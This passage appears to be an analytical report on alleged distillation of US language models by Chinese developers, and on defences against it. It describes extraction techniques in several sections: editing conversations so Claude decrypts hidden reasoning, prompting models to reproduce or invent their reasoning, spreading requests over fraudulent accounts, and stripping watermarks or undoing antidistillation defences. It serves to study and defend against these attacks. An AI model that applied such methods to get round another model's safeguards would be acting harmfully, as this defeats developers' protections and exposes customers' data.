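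Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, payment patterns and other data about the requests. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These details make the attributions plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records.

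In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged in a memo that China was running a deliberate campaign against US models, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July. The company said K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). Within a week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

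The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that Fable launched on 1 July and K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about two weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is long enough for some fine-tuning but much too short to pretrain a model of K3's size. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

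### The joint advisory

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation formally in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

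Billions of tokens are enough to make a difference, since DeepSeek fine-tuned its own distilled students on a little over four billion. But pretraining a large model takes trillions, so the quantity alone doesn't justify the word "core".

The advisory's dates are a more serious problem. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Three of them (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were released early enough to have been used.

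DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names, so the agencies may have meant later versions. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, whose low cost and strong results drew so much attention. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That criticism may be fair, but a list with these dates can't show how much distilled data the original models used. DeepSeek acknowledges only the OpenAI answers that happened to be on web pages in its pretraining data.

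The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download and run, so distilling it would not require secret access.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable to train K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published the same month, mentions Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models, but not Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, but the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.AI, which gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered.

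### Anthropic's September figures

In that report, Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The agencies' advisory names all of them except Xiaomi and SenseTime, and it also names StepFun. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's findings, which the company shares with the authorities, so the overlap is not strong confirmation.

The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures. The last column divides each September count by the length of its period.

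| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
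| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | | |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The September count for Alibaba overlaps with the one from June, so the two can't be added. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later recognised earlier traffic it had missed.

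Only some of these exchanges were training examples. Anthropic says that most of Z.AI's requests during ten days in June were for cleaning up text it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge the quality of answers, and Alibaba used it to help build its training systems. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

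If that account is correct, the copying also exposed private data of a kind that membership inference doesn't measure. The forwarded requests included passwords, company documents and police records, and the customers probably didn't know these were going to a US company.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the reasoning it collected from Claude, but doesn't explain how it linked the text to those versions. Traffic to Claude could show that Alibaba collected the text, but not which models were trained on it. Alibaba's staff may have revealed more when they used Claude for their own research.

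At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts, beginning in early July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

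### The Chinese replies

The fullest reply has come from the Chinese government. In July it rejected the claims about K3 and said that China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, the day after the joint advisory, the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis.

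The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks. In its reply, the ministry didn't address the allegations about false accounts and stolen payment cards, which a general defence of distillation can't rebut.

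The companies have said less. Moonshot didn't respond to questions about K3 from the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop before the site published its story in July. Z.AI didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions in November about delays to its next model.

### How much distillation explains

Piyush Sharma, head of the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with 28.8 million exchanges "the goal was clearly replication". The volume may well show that Alibaba's operators wanted to replicate the model, but none of the published counts of exchanges measures how much a student model improved.

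The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learns. Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned more facts from a few thousand questions on the right subject than from a much larger set of general conversations. So the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful, and many of Alibaba's 151 million could have added almost nothing.

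Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve a student model's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a student can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the collected text contains little about them, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer. The report gives no measurements for these claims. They are plausible, since general reasoning helps with most subjects and a student learns to refuse only if its training text contains refusals. But they don't establish how much distillation improved the particular Chinese models in dispute.

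Benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering either, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP. The report accepts that Chinese engineering has made real advances. On the index it uses, which combines more than 50 tests, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap widened during 2025, when the agencies say several distillation campaigns were under way, but it might have widened further without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures by Anthropic and the agencies don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI industry.

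The most direct evidence would come from training the same student model with and without the collected text. Nobody outside these companies can do that, but a rough comparison became possible in late 2026, when US developers made distillation harder. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

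This suggests that the distilled text mattered to Z.AI, or at least that the company had planned around having it. But this is one anonymous person's account of one model, and new US limits on computing power were threatening to delay the release further. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, which suggests that chips are at least as important to it as other companies' text.

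Several Chinese developers very probably collected answers from US models on a large scale, and those answers probably saved them time on reasoning and programming. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that distillation is the core of how they build models.

### The legal position

Breach of contract is the simplest claim for a US developer to make. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to TechInformed, Google also considers extraction a breach of its terms and says it may respond with takedowns and legal action. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. A developer that won in a US court could still find it hard to collect damages from a company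 whose assets are in China.

Trade secret law may apply more broadly. US federal law protects valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It prohibits obtaining a secret through misrepresentation but permits reverse engineering, and distillation through accounts under false names has features of both. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because any customer can read them. A developer would have a better case over the model's hidden reasoning, because the developer uses technical measures to withhold it.

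Copyright is a less promising basis for a claim. US copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own isn't protected, and some developers' terms give the customer any rights that do exist in the answers. Copyright also doesn't cover methods, so a student model that learned how Claude approaches a problem, without repeating Claude's wording, probably wouldn't infringe even if the answers were protected. Fraud with stolen cards or login details, however, is illegal whatever the buyer does with the answers.

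No US court appears to have ruled on these accusations, and the US government has threatened more action than it has taken. In June, a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after the release of K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models built through theft.

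Congress has considered two bills. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes the other, a milder bipartisan proposal from October that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation.

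The measures that did take effect in November were about chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. A few days later the department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of chips to China. Anthropic had argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for such controls, because companies with fewer chips can do less training on copied text. Its account of distillation also serves its long-standing support for export controls.

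### The charge of inconsistency

The US developers trained their models on books, articles and code, often without asking the owners, so critics find it odd that the developers object when someone trains on their models' answers. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's description of extraction as intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position".

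The developers reply that they object to the deception, not the technique. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method, and defines the illicit kind as a covert, large-scale campaign to replicate a model's abilities without authorisation, typically with the help of fraud. This is a good argument against someone who pays with stolen cards, but a weaker one when the complaint is about authorisation, because many authors never authorised the use of their books either. The developers usually respond that training on published work is fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows it without permission. A distiller could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers, and would have a stronger case because those answers probably have no copyright.

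China's charge of double standards has a similar weakness. The commerce ministry says some US companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. A US company therefore has permission to train on R1's answers, whereas Anthropic says it never gave permission to distil its models.

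## Defences against copying, and what they cost

Courts and sanctions have so far done little to stop unauthorised copying, so developers mostly rely on technical defences. An answer that is clear and correct enough to help a customer is usually also a good training example, so these defences tend either to make answers worse for everyone or to depend on telling copiers apart from customers.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

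The simplest defence for a classifier is to return only its top answer. This lowers the accuracy of the best data-free students by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, though it protects small models much less. Honest users also lose the confidence score, so a hospital, for example, can't use it to send every scan below 90 per cent confidence to a specialist.

Hiding a language model's probabilities achieves less, because anyone can estimate them by sampling the same prompt many times. Developers instead concentrate on hiding the model's reasoning, and most large services now show customers only a short summary of it. 许 (2026) reports Anthropic's measurement of the effect in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, while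 one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The student trained on summaries could still program well, but the report doesn't give its score before training, so it's unclear how much of that ability came from the summaries.

Hidden reasoning can also leak. Claude's programming interface returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back at each turn so the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The interface now rejects a block if the earlier messages, tools or system instructions have changed. This check applies to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and, on four other models, to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

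Many legitimate programs also edit earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through. Their developers have to rewrite that code or let the interface discard the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that discarding it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which customers pay for.

OpenAI has made a similar change, which it describes in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. But distillers work in bulk, and if every attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, 100,000 attempts would produce about 200 successes. The tests also cover only the techniques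 that OpenAI's own staff tried.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the model's reasoning and need it to supervise automated work, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out that sign. This is probably the biggest drawback of hiding reasoning, and it affects the customers who give models the most independence.

Encryption also can't protect new reasoning that the model writes on request. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This may differ from the model's original reasoning, but a student model can still imitate it as a worked solution.

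### Teachers trained to mislead students

An owner can instead leave the probabilities visible and make them misleading. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call a model trained for this purpose a nasty teacher. They first train an ordinary network A and fix its weights. They then train the nasty teacher T, usually with the same design, to minimise

L = CE(p_T(x), y) − ω · τ² · KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_A(x))

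The first term is the cross-entropy with the true label y, which keeps the top answer correct. The second pushes T's probabilities as far as possible from the ordinary network's, at temperature τ. The weight ω balances the two terms, and was only 0.004 on CIFAR-10. The finished teacher may give a picture of a bird a high score for "dog" as well, although the two classes have little in common. A student trained on these soft labels learns false relations between the classes.

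The teachers in the first five rows below were ResNet-18s, and their students trained on the original images. In the last two rows, the teachers were ResNet-34s and the students trained on synthetic images made with DAFL.

| Dataset and student | Student without a teacher | Student of a normal teacher | Student of a nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
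| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 61.45% | 44.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, data-free | not applicable | 92.49% | 86.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, data-free | not applicable | 71.06% | 65.67% |

The collapse of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, is the most dramatic result but not the most useful, because a copier who has the original images and labels could train on them without the teacher and reach 69.12 per cent accuracy. The defence matters more against a copier without that option, and in tests of that case it lowered the student's accuracy by only five or six points.

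For honest users, the nasty teachers were between 0.02 and 2.6 points less accurate. Their probabilities also stopped being meaningful, which accuracy figures don't measure, so someone who relies on the second most likely answer would be badly misled.

Ma, Chen and colleagues say their data-free students have access only to the teacher's probabilities. But DAFL trains its generator with gradients that pass through the teacher, so the test doesn't cover a copier who can only send queries. The team also applied DeepInversion to a nasty teacher and got distorted images, but they report no accuracy for students trained on those images.

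The weakness of this defence is that the top answers remain correct. The nasty CIFAR-10 teacher in the first two rows was still 94.56 per cent accurate, so a copier can discard its probabilities and still get good hard labels. At best, this defence protects about as well as returning only the top answer. The teachers that Hong, Chen and colleagues studied give useless answers on unfamiliar images, which is a more direct defence against substitute inputs but also fails honest customers whose pictures differ from the training data.

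### Reasoning that is harder to learn from

For language models, researchers have tried to make the visible reasoning a poor training text while keeping the final answer correct. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues, does this when the teacher chooses each token. Instead of sampling from its usual probabilities p_T, the teacher chooses token v with a probability proportional to

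exp(ln p_T(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v))

Here Δ(v) estimates how much worse training on token v would make a student at some task. The owner can't know which student a copier will use, so the estimate comes from a small stand-in model, the proxy student. The setting λ controls how strongly the teacher favours harmful tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60 per cent chance, "therefore" 30 and "hence" 10, at a temperature of 1. If λ · Δ is 1 for "hence" and 0 for the others, the chance of "hence" rises to about 23 per cent. A single choice like this hardly matters to a reader, but the effect accumulates over thousands of tokens.

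The reasoning often gets visibly worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition in the output of antidistillation sampling. It also found that Defensive Output Generation, another method from 2025, abruptly changes the subject or repeats itself in different words. Copiers can remove such text with a simple filter or have a small language model flag it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher sometimes reasoned in another language when answering an English question. Its final answers stayed correct, so tests that measure only the teacher's accuracy would not detect the damage. Running the proxy student alongside the teacher also means that every answer takes more computation to generate.

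Later methods try to keep the text readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished. Among other changes, it removes the teacher's remarks to itself, which give a reader little information but strongly affect training because they are hard for the student to predict. A 32B student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.17 to 46.88 per cent when it trained on the rewritten text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* instead focuses on the few sentences that most affect the rest of the reasoning, to make its changes harder to detect. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) also rewrite the teacher's reasoning, and use the same step to insert a watermark.

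The distinction between original and synthetic inputs matters less here than for images, because the questions in these tests usually come from public sets of mathematics problems and the teacher writes the text that the student learns from. It matters more whether the copier adapts to the defence. *The Distillation Game* compared passive students, which train on whatever they receive, with adaptive ones, which give more weight to the most valuable examples. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability. Against adaptive students, defences that need a lot of computation had only a small advantage over one that needs little, which combines the probabilities of the teacher and a proxy student. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

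A copier can also get round the defence with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student with half a billion weights on reasoning that antidistillation sampling had altered, at three strengths, and then applied reinforcement learning. It reports that this easily broke the protection, which makes sense because rewards for correct answers discourage bad habits that the student picked up from the text. Reinforcement learning needs more computing power and a supply of problems with answers that a program can check. Large developers have both, so antidistillation may be better at stopping amateurs than the companies that US developers accuse of copying.

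### Detecting and limiting bulk use

Changing everyone's answers is wasteful if only a few accounts are copying the model, so developers also try to find those accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations focused on one skill. Anthropic uses systems that detect these patterns and prompts meant to draw out reasoning.

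Distillers respond to blocking by spreading their requests over more accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Blocking the whole network also cuts off those customers, some of whom may not know that their access is unauthorised. Anthropic has also tightened the checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often used them to open accounts.

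Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the number of answers a distiller can collect, along with computing power, among the things that determine how capable the student becomes. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more exact claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

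This figure counts only Claude's hidden reasoning. It excludes ordinary answers, summaries and reasoning that Claude writes afresh, all of which can train a student. It also depends on recognising distillers, so it misses anyone who has learned to look like a normal customer. It measures the text collected and not the ability of any student trained on it.

Even a 99 per cent cut in the reasoning tokens that distillers collect may leave them with a large number. As a rough guide, if each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 reasoning tokens, a cut of 90 to 99 per cent would leave between 1.5 and 15 billion. DeepSeek's distilled student models needed only about four billion. Distillers can also keep using what they collected earlier, or move to a service with weaker defences.

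The measures behind the figure include the checks on edited conversations, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for repeated attempts. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. That rate is impressive, but distillation is rare compared with ordinary use. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the classifier blocked every such request, then at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of the blocked requests would come from honest users.

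Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers. Honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. The company has lost income too. It says it turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers, and that a developer who does nothing keeps that income.

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends three measures. The first is to watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions used far more than one person would need. The second is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful as training data. The third is for model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since a campaign spread over several services may look small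 in any one company's records.

Sharing records would counter the distillers' main way of hiding, but it would also let more companies see data about honest customers. Secretly altering answers is riskier, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why and might rely on them. The agencies say that Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so distillers might notice the altered answers sooner than honest customers would.

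Anthropic has tried hidden limits for a related purpose. It announced that they would restrict Claude Fable 5's help with developing competing models, and expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The company's measures against distillation were visible to users at the time. Anthropic later apologised in a statement that Willison reproduces. It said that invisible safeguards were quicker to introduce because users can't probe them, but called choosing them "the wrong tradeoff".

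### Proving descent afterwards

If a copier gets past these defences, the owner may still want to prove that the student was copied from their model. Any two accurate models give similar answers, so the owner needs to find a trait in the student that an independent model would almost never have.

A watermark in text can provide it. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding text select a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the green list, before each token. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices little, but someone with the key can count them. If g of n tokens are green, the evidence is

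z = (g − γn) / √(n · γ · (1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time a token is chosen, and a student model trained on watermarked text chooses green tokens 27 per cent of the time. In 1,000 tokens of its writing, z would be about 1.5, and chance alone would give a value at least that high 7 per cent of the time. In 100,000 tokens, z would be about 15, which is far too high to attribute to chance. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so the tester has to discard repeated passages.

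Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that such traces pass to students. With access to the student's weights, the researchers detected the watermark with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text carried it. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data therefore doesn't reliably hide them.

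A student model trained on watermarked text can inherit the watermark, but a copier can remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues removed the inherited watermark completely, either by paraphrasing the training text in a way that targeted the mark or by counteracting the mark in the finished student. The second method kept what the student had learned and needed little computation. A watermark is therefore most useful against a copier who doesn't suspect it is there.

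A watermark in a student model shows that the student trained on the teacher's text, but not who collected that text or how. The student could have acquired a faint watermark from answers that other people had posted online.

Owners of classifiers can use a fingerprint, a set of inputs on which copies of the teacher give the same unusual answer while independent models don't. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) used slightly altered images that fool a teacher and its students but not other networks. The test separated copies from independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 compared with 0.63 for earlier fingerprints. But it covered a limited collection of networks, so it can't establish that false accusations are as rare as one in a million. An owner could also plant a harmless backdoor as a mark, but this would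 be unreliable against data-free copying, which passes on only some backdoors.

Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data, without the owner having to plant or search for anything. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced it in *Dataset Inference* (2021). It relies on a classifier's tendency to place its training examples further from its decision boundaries than new examples. The owner measures how much noise it takes to change the suspect model's answer on some private training images, then does the same with similar images that the teacher never saw. If the training images consistently need more noise, the suspect probably learned from them, directly or through the teacher. With only 50 training images, the test identified stolen models, including students that had never seen the original data, with more than 99 per cent confidence on four datasets.

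That confidence depends on how innocent models score on the test. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the test can give a confident but false match for a model that someone trained independently on different data of the same kind. They also found that a thief can escape detection by training the copy to resist small changes to its inputs, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Even if the error rate really were 1 per cent, it would be too high for a wide search, since an owner who tested 200 innocent models would expect to accuse two.

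Dataset inference relies on the same kind of leak as membership inference, but the model's owner uses it instead of an attacker. Protecting the training records with differential privacy would therefore probably weaken the owner's evidence of theft.

### When the weights are public

Most of these defences fail once the owner releases the weights. Whoever downloads the model can read its probabilities and its reasoning, and the owner gets no usage records. Antidistillation sampling and the usual text watermark change how the teacher chooses tokens, so a copier running the teacher on their own computer can leave them out. An owner can train misleading behaviour or a watermark into the weights before release, but the copier can fine-tune the model to weaken it. The nasty teachers are poorly suited to release because, as Ma, Chen and colleagues found, the teachers' internal features looked much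 like a normal network's and most of the change was in the last layer.

The remaining defences are the licence and any surviving proof that the copy came from the original. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using the model's output to improve language models outside the Llama family, while the licence for Llama 3.1 allows it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". To enforce such a condition, Meta would have to show that a student model learned from Llama, and a copier who runs Llama privately leaves no accounts or payment records to trace.
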